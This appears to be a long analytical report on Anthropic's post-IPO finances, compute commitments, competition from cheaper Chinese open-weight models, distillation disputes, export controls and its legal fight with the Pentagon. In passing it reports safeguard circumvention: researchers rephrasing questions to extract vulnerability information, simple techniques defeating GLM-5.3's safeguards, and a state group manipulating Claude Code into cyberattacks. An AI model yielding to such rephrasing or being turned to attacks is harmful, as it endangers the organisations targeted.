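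The jump to $895.4 billion is harder to explain, because this total leaves out the later TPU capacity. A likely reason is that it includes long leases that the supplier-by-supplier counts missed. Kahn's $475 billion of cloud services and Forlini's $417 billion of deals lasting up to 20 years add up to $892 billion, close to the total. The match could be a coincidence, and the sum is valid only if the two groups do not overlap. Forlini also writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion on December 31, 2025, which is more likely to be an accounting date than the day all the deals were signed.

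Adding the later TPU capacity to the November figure brings the total above $1 trillion. But none of the larger totals shows how much Anthropic must pay if it wants to stop because, as Zinner points out, they mix minimum payments with contracts that either side can end and estimates that depend on delivery. Tully's $441 billion comes closest to showing that amount, although it predates the full November count.

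The timing of the payments matters more than the total. According to the November 10 amendment, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion for the three and a quarter years from October 2027, an average of $117 billion a year, which is well above the first year's amount. The remaining $449 billion averages about $30 billion a year over the 15 years from 2031.

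### Fixed payments and customers who can leave

Anthropic buys computing power on long contracts but sells mostly on short ones. Many customers' contracts let them use less or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. If they do, Anthropic may have to keep paying for the idle capacity until 2033 or 2036.

Like many businesses, Anthropic has fixed costs and customers who can leave. Unusually, its commitments assume sales it has not yet made. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash to meet them.

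Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering businesses lower prices per token if they sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with minimum spending. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of "remaining performance obligations", or contracted revenue that it has not yet earned. Even if all of it arrived within a year, it would cover only about 15% of the $70.7 billion due. The rest has to come from customers who are free to leave or from cash Anthropic already has.

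### One year's bill against one year's revenue

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is an annual rate of $67.8 billion. To show how much depends on growth, the table compares an example compute bill of $70 billion with revenue that stays at this pace, falls by a quarter or rises by half.

| Revenue over the year | Revenue | Left after the $70 billion bill | Left after other costs too |
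|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $67.8 billion | –$2.2 billion | –$20.7 billion |
| A quarter lower | $50.9 billion | –$19.1 billion | –$37.6 billion |
| Half higher | $101.7 billion | +$31.7 billion | +$13.2 billion |

The last column uses a rough estimate of Anthropic's other costs. Subtracting adjusted profit of $2.46 billion and compute costs of $9.86 billion from third-quarter revenue leaves about $4.6 billion for costs such as salaries, marketing and the share of sales that goes to cloud partners, or $18.5 billion over a year. The estimate excludes share-based pay and holds other costs steady, although the partners' share would rise and fall with sales.

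On these assumptions, Anthropic would break even with revenue of $88.5 billion, about 30% above its third-quarter pace. Its run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, closing more than half of that gap in a month.

Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter were equivalent to $39.4 billion a year, so a $70 billion bill would cover nearly 80% more computing at the same average price. In the flat case, revenue would not grow despite that added capacity, which would mean either that many machines were idle or that the price of AI had fallen steeply.

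The example leaves out several things that could make the year easier or harder. Anthropic could end the SpaceX contracts, which would save at least $9 billion by the end of September 2027 if the $70 billion includes their full fees. Suppliers may deliver late, and Microsoft has already told its investors that some of the chips it rents from others are behind schedule. Anthropic might also need more short-term capacity beyond its commitments. Payments do not always fall in the same period as the costs in the accounts.

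The biggest omission is Anthropic's cash. According to Sean, the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30 and could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit arrangements. It could therefore pay for even the worst of the three cases from its reserves, without any money from the IPO.

Those reserves would not last if revenue stayed flat for several years. Anthropic's IPO, priced at $83 a share (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*), raised about $79 billion before fees, bringing its cash and investments to about $211 billion. From October 2027, average commitments of $117 billion a year and other costs of $18.5 billion would exceed flat revenue by about $68 billion a year, and the money would run out around the middle of 2030. This estimate ignores credit, cancellations and new contracts, and Anthropic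 would cut spending long before then. But it suggests that the serious danger is a long period of weak growth rather than one bad year.

### The case for the spending

Anthropic's spending on short-term contracts suggests that it has been short of compute, which is the best argument for buying more. More capacity on long-term contracts would have lowered the bill for the same work.

Anthropic's past compute commitments have also proved worthwhile. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had reserved in advance. Its operations used $1.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025 but generated $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

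Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has spent very little of what investors gave it, since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. This is true, and it gives the company time to correct a mistake. But $110.8 billion came from financing in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic had held most of the money for only a few months. The balance shows that investors were willing to pay for the expansion, but it is much weaker evidence that customers will.

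Anthropic also benefits from having several suppliers. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has spent years building software that assigns each job to suitable hardware. If one supplier is late or expensive, Anthropic can move some of the work to another, although it would still owe the first any minimum payment.

### The case against it

Falling prices could hurt Anthropic even if no customer left. Suppose competition forced it to charge 25% less per token while customers used the same number of tokens. Revenue would fall by a quarter, as in the second case above, but the machines would be as busy as before, leaving no spare capacity to give up. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it may have to cut prices. Greater use could make up for lower prices, but Anthropic would then need more compute for the same revenue.

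Compute costs are also rising faster than revenue again. They grew by about 77% in the third quarter, while revenue grew by 47%, which raised the cost from 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Much of this increase is due to expensive short-term contracts, and the ratio should improve as cheaper long-term capacity arrives. If it does not, the previous year's improvement will look more like the result of an exceptional jump in sales.

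Anthropic's debt looks small beside its cash, though Anthropic calls it "substantial". Ortutay puts the debt at $6.2 billion. Amazon holds the same amount in old interest-free loans, which are probably this debt. The loans did not convert into shares because that would have raised Amazon's stake above its 12% limit.

Other companies are borrowing much more to supply Anthropic with chips. In June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Smalera. Anthropic's rent would repay the lenders, and Broadcom would cover part of the loss if the chips were worth too little. By August such deals had reached $71 billion, Forkast reported. The loans were designed to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, but Anthropic still has to pay the rent. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic credit line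 could exceed $10 billion ahead of IPO* reported on August 20 that Anthropic was also arranging a large credit facility of its own.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more, and Broadcom offered up to $42 billion towards the rent on its equipment. These companies have good reason to help Anthropic through a difficult year, because they would lose an investment and a major customer if it failed.

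However, Google and Amazon attach conditions to their funding. Google can postpone some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so the money could be unavailable just when weak sales made Anthropic need it. Amazon releases its funding in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, which rewards Anthropic for expanding further. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, expects shareholders to look for progress towards a business that no longer needs regular funding from investors and suppliers.

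Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI products that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that these companies could put their own computing needs first, and that they could use what they learn about its business as suppliers to inform their strategies. A supplier with a large stake in Anthropic has less to gain from harming it, but in a chip shortage that supplier would still have to choose between Anthropic's needs and its own.

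## Cheaper Chinese models

In August 2026, several Chinese companies were selling capable AI models for much less than Anthropic charged for its best ones. Investors asked about these models directly. Their question about open-weight models and profit margins probably also concerned China, since most leading open-weight models were Chinese.

### The models and their prices

DeepSeek, Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) and Moonshot AI stood out that summer. DeepSeek had released its V4 model in the spring. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August among the year's main releases. Kimi K3 caused the most surprise when it came out on July 16, less than four weeks before the Journal's article. Moonshot said that it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, and analysts had not expected a Chinese model of that class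 until early 2027, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026).

AI companies set prices per million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) and charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). The table combines Gordon's July prices with those in Morph's *Kimi K3 vs Claude* (2026) and AnotherWrapper's *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* (2026).

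| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | $1 | $5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $3 | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | | $0.87 |

A programming task that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $25 with Fable 5, $12.50 with Opus 5, $7.50 with Kimi K3 and $5 with Sonnet 5. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was therefore cheaper than Kimi K3, the most capable Chinese model. DeepSeek was far cheaper than both, but it raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on August 16, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). That would bring the $0.87 output price in the table to between $2 and $4.

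Prices per token are only a rough guide to what customers pay, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Willison (2026) found that Sonnet 5 splits the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 3,341 tokens, compared with 2,356 for the previous Sonnet. Customers also pay for the long reasoning that models write out before they answer. A better comparison is the total cost of running a fixed set of tests, which Artificial Analysis publishes. In a chart that Willison reproduced in October, the tests cost $2,503 with GLM-5.3, $3,658 with Kimi K3, $8,708 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $13,129 with Fable 5.1. Kimi K3's price per token was only a quarter below that of Opus 5.5, but its total cost was 58% lower. Cheap competition also came from Google, whose Gemini 4 Argon cost $2,407 at an introductory price.

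### Why many companies can sell the same model

The price of a closed model such as Claude has to cover the cost of developing it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a cloud company can offer it to customers without having paid for the research. The company's costs are chips, electricity and staff. If it charges far more than these, customers can get the same model from another host.

Kimi K3 shows a limit to this. When Moonshot published the weights on July 27, seven hosts were already selling the model through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Most of them charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. The licence is probably part of the reason. Willison reports that companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

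Chinese developers also had to economise because US export controls kept the best chips from them. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had concentrated on research and efficiency instead.

### How much people used them

Measured in tokens, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek took first place by number of requests on August 3, ending Google's 51-week run there. These figures, from Mozilla, cover only traffic through OpenRouter, whose users are developers who can switch models easily, and exclude customers such as a bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud.

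Gordon reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue exceeded $200 million in the spring, less than 0.5% of Anthropic's $47 billion run rate in May. Part of the difference comes from Moonshot's lower prices, and its figure excludes what other hosts earn from its models. But Chinese models could account for a large share of the tokens developers use and only a small share of what businesses spend on AI.

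### Anthropic's answer

According to 凤凰网, Amodei publicly played down the threat, arguing that most users want the most capable model available and that Chinese models trail the best by at least several months.

The argument holds only if the gap lasts and buyers care about it. If a model as good as last winter's Claude can do a customer's work, a six-month gap won't stop that customer from switching.

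### How far behind the Chinese models were

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by how much earlier a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

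*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the gap for models released since January, using the research group Epoch AI's own index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's other estimates. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a wider gap for cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks the gap on another Artificial Analysis index.

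| Date | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | Average | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| July 27, 2026 | General | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Raschka |
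| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight models as a group | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 16, 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 3, 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

Raschka's three months and Barry's six to seven differ mainly because they measure different abilities. Closed models made an unusual leap in cybersecurity in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Open-weight models had more catching up to do in cybersecurity than in general ability.

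The two estimates also compare different models. Barry's used GLM-5.3 and came almost three weeks before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

The gap also depends on when it is measured, because under Raschka's method it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3, although its score was the same.

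Public benchmarks may overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put their lag behind closed models at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. The true gap may also be wider because, according to Raschka, laboratories may reach a score privately well before they release the model.

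In August, "at least several months" was a fair description of the gap. Moonshot's comparison of K3 with Fable 5 was too generous to K3, judging by Raschka's index, where K3 only matched the level that closed models had reached in April. The gap narrowed in the autumn. On October 23, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 on its current index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Fable 5.2, released less than three weeks later, scored well above Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. Anthropic seems able to stay ahead, but only a few months after each advance, customers can get something similar for less.

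Anthropic has described the gap differently to different audiences. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on the company's website on September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and warned that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. A model can be good at attacking software and still be a worse product for a business, so this doesn't contradict what executives told investors. But Anthropic benefits when officials take Chinese models seriously and when investors do not, so measurements by outsiders deserve more weight than what the company tells either group.

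### Whether buyers want the best model

The claim that most users want the most capable model was already doubtful in August, if taken literally. Spending on Fable 5, then Anthropic's best widely available model, had levelled off at about 11% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's tools, according to Ramp data from 70,000 companies, reported by the Financial Times and relayed by Wealth Professional. Opus 5, a cheaper model launched in late July, overtook it within weeks. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested almost $1 billion in Anthropic, told the Financial Times that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier."

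The cheaper model these customers chose was one of Anthropic's, so the Ramp figures are stronger evidence against the stated reason for optimism than against the optimism itself.

Companies were also dividing work between suppliers. DoorDash's chief technology officer said in July that it gave "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used Kimi to help build its own coding model. In a Mozilla survey of software developers, 50% used both open and closed models, 29% only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Drew Breunig, a writer on AI whom Willison quotes, said in August that Fable was incredible, but Opus, Kimi K3 and even GLM were good enough for most of the code his team needed, so "we started to think about what work went where."

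The same survey suggests that Anthropic has a different advantage, because closed models are easier to deploy. Open models reached production, meaning everyday use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Infrastructure cost was an obstacle for 27% of developers, and security, privacy or compliance for 26%, while only 17% cited inadequate performance by open models. Closed models usually come with the security certificates and data agreements that large companies require. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so its evidence that open models are hard to use is more persuasive than its headline that they have "caught up".

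Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, thinks demand will last for both the most intelligent models and cheaper open ones. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he writes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but that costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a given task. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects open models to gain share in repetitive automated work. On this view, Anthropic can keep charging a premium only if its newest models keep making new kinds of work possible, because it will lose pricing power over work that open models can also do.

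Prices since August fit this view. Fable 5.2 launched in November at $8 and $40, a fifth less than Fable 5, and Haiku 5.5 cost a tenth as much as Haiku 4.5. Moonshot's prices fell by a larger percentage than Fable's, to $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Anthropic's best model went from 3.3 times the price of Moonshot's to four times, even though Anthropic had lowered its own prices. OpenAI made similar cuts, and competition with OpenAI may explain Anthropic's cuts just as well as Chinese competition does.

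Cheap Chinese models probably didn't cause Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown, even though it came just after Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared. If they had, OpenAI should have slowed too, since its best models were also expensive.

### When the cheaper model wins

A business choosing between two models should care about more than the price of an attempt. A failed attempt also costs something, such as an engineer's time to find and fix the error. The comparison is:

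expected cost = price of an attempt + chance of failure × cost of a failure

Morph's *Kimi K3 vs Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports Together AI's test of the two models on programming tasks. Fable 5 solved 69.9% of the tasks at the first attempt and Kimi K3 solved 68.5%, but K3 solved about 2.8 times as many tasks per dollar. By these figures, an attempt with Fable 5 cost about 2.86 times as much as one with K3. Both Morph and Together AI sell access to open-weight models, so they have an interest in the result.

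| Cost of a failure | Expected cost with Kimi K3 | Expected cost with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.15 | $5.87 |
| $100 | $32.50 | $32.96 |
| $500 | $158.50 | $153.36 |

The two models break even when a failure costs $133, which is the difference in price divided by the difference in failure rates ($1.86 ÷ 0.014). Kimi K3 is the better choice when a failure costs less than that, and Fable 5 when it costs more. Willison cites median pay of $330,000 a year for a software engineer at Uber, or about $165 an hour over 2,000 hours. At that rate, $133 pays for about 48 minutes of work.

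The result depends a lot on the difference in failure rates, which was only 1.4 percentage points in this test and could be partly chance. The difference may be much larger on harder tasks. If K3 failed ten percentage points more often than Fable 5, the break-even point would fall to about $19, or seven minutes of the engineer's time, and Fable 5 would usually be the better choice despite its higher price.

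AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so paying more for the stronger model did not raise the success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A company can also use both models, trying K3 first and sending only the failures to Fable 5, if an automatic test can show whether the work is right. The average cost would be $1 + 0.315 × $2.86 = $1.90 per task, a third less than using Fable 5 for everything. Anthropic would receive 90 cents per task instead of $2.86. This should worry investors more than the loss of whole customers, because Anthropic could keep every customer and still lose most of the revenue from some kinds of work. Programming, its main business, is especially exposed because software is easier to test automatically than legal advice or a medical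 opinion. Anthropic's best defence is to supply the cheap first attempt too, with Sonnet or Haiku.

### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic argues that Chinese companies stay close partly by copying, using a method called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce good answers. Many developers distil their own large models into smaller ones, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

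On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. By July it had also accused Z.ai and Alibaba, according to Gordon. In May the company published a policy paper urging Washington to preserve America's lead. The Register's *Anthropic urges Uncle Sam to kneecap China's AI ambitions before 2028* reports that Anthropic thinks that lead is small because of Chinese talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation.

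Anthropic has trouble keeping Chinese users out. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company barred majority Chinese-owned companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. But Osawa writes in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Claude "quietly flourished in China" because businesses got around the ban. Willison describes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who pool accounts and sell access at a discount. Some get that access through free trials or stolen credit cards. Most of their customers want cheap tokens or a way around the ban, but some collect answers for distillation, and Anthropic cannot easily tell these customers apart.

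Chinese commentators called the accusation a case of "the thief crying thief", pointing out that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data collected without permission, as ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* recounts. The technology site 36Kr argued that Anthropic had timed the accusation to win favour during its contract dispute with the Pentagon. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked the May paper for proposing to slow China's development instead of cooperating. In September, China's foreign ministry objected to another call from Amodei to curb Chinese AI, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026).

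Neither the charge of hypocrisy nor Anthropic's commercial interest in restrictions shows that the accusation is false. It is harder to establish how much distillation contributes. If Chinese models depended on it heavily, better enforcement would widen the gap and protect Anthropic's prices. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5.1 in October, which suggests that copying Claude can't be the whole explanation, since a copy would not normally overtake the original. An American company, Thinking Machines, has also trained on a Chinese model's output, using Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

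### The November rule on chips

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centers abroad. In late August, The Information reported that the Trump administration was working on a rule to limit this remote access. The rule took effect on November 19, so investors in the August meetings could not have counted on it. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

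Rented capacity matters because China has little of its own. About 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). By Raschka's method, a model that was 64 days behind at its release would be about 14 months behind after a year without a successor. The gap for open-weight models as a group would grow much less, because other developers would release models in the meantime.

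The rule will probably slow Chinese laboratories, but the extent depends on how many licences the government grants and how well it can trace who is using a data center. It will help Anthropic less than it hurts those laboratories, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public and American hosts can keep selling it for every task it does well enough. Cheap open-weight models can also come from outside China. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, and Raschka puts it about six months behind the best closed models. Mozilla notes that Washington also considered banning open-weight models in the summer and decided against it.

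A chip shortage could raise Chinese prices, which would ease the pressure on Anthropic sooner than a wider gap would. The shortage could also lead to more of the efficiency gains that made these models cheap.

### China in the prospectus

Anthropic expressed more concern about China in its October prospectus than executives reportedly did in August. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reviews the prospectus's warnings. Anthropic writes that stricter regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated countries develop and sell products faster. It also says that others have tried to distil, extract or reverse-engineer its models, including through systematic queries, and that this could help competitors launch cheaper products and could make Claude less distinctive. Investors had raised a similar concern. However, companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus to protect themselves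 from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that executives privately thought the threat was large.

Several warnings concern access to customers. The US government could stop Anthropic from serving users with links to China, and China could restrict American models in return. Anthropic already officially stays out of the Chinese market, so the immediate loss might be small, but wider rules could affect customers in other countries. A US Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 also limits the data Anthropic may give to partners, employees and investors with certain Chinese connections. The company says it has voluntarily reported breaches of export rules to the government, and that outsiders have got around its controls. In June, the US government briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

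The prospectus also describes security threats. Anthropic says with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code in September 2025 to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Zhou stresses that this attribution is Anthropic's own. The company also regards its model weights as a target for state espionage. Anyone who stole them could run Claude itself instead of imitating it through distillation.

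Anthropic's most serious warning may be that a conflict or blockade in Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. Anthropic buys chips from several companies, but that would offer little protection because most of them rely on the same Taiwanese manufacturer.

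## The dispute with the Trump administration

At the August meetings, investors asked how tensions with the Trump administration could affect Anthropic's growth. No report gives the executives' answer. In late February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes, the Pentagon announced that it would label the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. In June, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models. By the time of the meetings, those restrictions had ended and a judge had blocked the broadest of the Pentagon's measures, but Anthropic was still waiting for final rulings from two courts.

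### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

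The Pentagon worked under these terms for about two years. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to the military's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

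In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

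### What the government did

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The next week, the government formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, known by their section numbers, 3252 and 4713.

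| Measure | What it does | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked in March; Lin ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's post | Forbids military contractors, suppliers and partners any commercial dealings with Anthropic | Blocked in March; Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
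| Section 3252 designation | Excludes Anthropic from Pentagon purchases for national security computer systems | Blocked in March; Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| Section 4713 designation | Bars Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon, directly or through contractors | In force; an appeals court upheld it in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Hegseth's post was the most dangerous of these for Anthropic's business. Read literally, it covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have military contracts and together supply much of Anthropic's computing power. The Section 4713 designation is much narrower. It bars contractors from using Claude on work for the Pentagon but lets them use it for other customers, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8.

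### The lawsuits before August

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the two designations rested on different laws. In San Francisco, it challenged Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. Lin blocked all three on March 26 with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

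The section 4713 case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. Its judges refused on April 8 to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges deciding how the military obtains vital AI during a war. The court accepted that Anthropic had raised substantial objections and agreed to hear the case quickly. It held the hearing on May 19 but had not ruled when executives met investors in August.

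### The arguments

The Pentagon's basic argument was about who should control military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military needs full access to any Anthropic model built into its sensitive systems. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

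Michael set out the security case in a four-page memo, writing that AI models are vulnerable to manipulation and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

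Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. Once it has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it cannot change the model, shut it down or read what users type. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this and later dropped the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. It argued instead that the company might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version.

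The government's conduct also weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a threat. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

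The Pentagon has a good case for choosing another supplier, because a commander should not have to wonder whether a contract permits a lawful order. Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so. But this does not justify forbidding thousands of other companies to deal with Anthropic.

### The June export controls

Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on June 12, eleven days after announcing its confidential IPO filing. The Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed" export, so such an order affects American customers with foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic closed the models to everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

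Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, reportedly triggered the dispute. Its researchers found they could get Fable to give information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and they reported this to the White House. Some reports suggest they told Anthropic first. Amazon may simply have been alarmed, but it also competes with Anthropic.

Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives supported Anthropic in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They described the capability as normal in any model built to write secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed the letter and co-founded the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that taking the models offline would hurt defenders as well as attackers. He said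 the usual remedy is to tell the company and let it fix the problem.

The controls did not last long, and businesses were buying Fable 5 again by August. It accounted for 11% of their spending on Anthropic's tools. If it had the same share of all the company's third-quarter revenue, a month without it would have cost Anthropic about $620 million, or less if customers switched to Opus.

A company of Anthropic's size can absorb that loss. The greater concern for investors is that the government could take Anthropic's best model off the market almost overnight, without a new law or a court hearing. A longer order, or one that covered every Claude model, could threaten the whole business. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, expected the two sides to resolve the dispute within 48 hours and the same thing to happen again six weeks later.

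Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* suggested that investors search the prospectus for the word "deemed" and see whether Anthropic describes a working system for restricting access by nationality. Such a system might allow the company to obey a similar order and keep serving its American users.

### The rulings after the meetings

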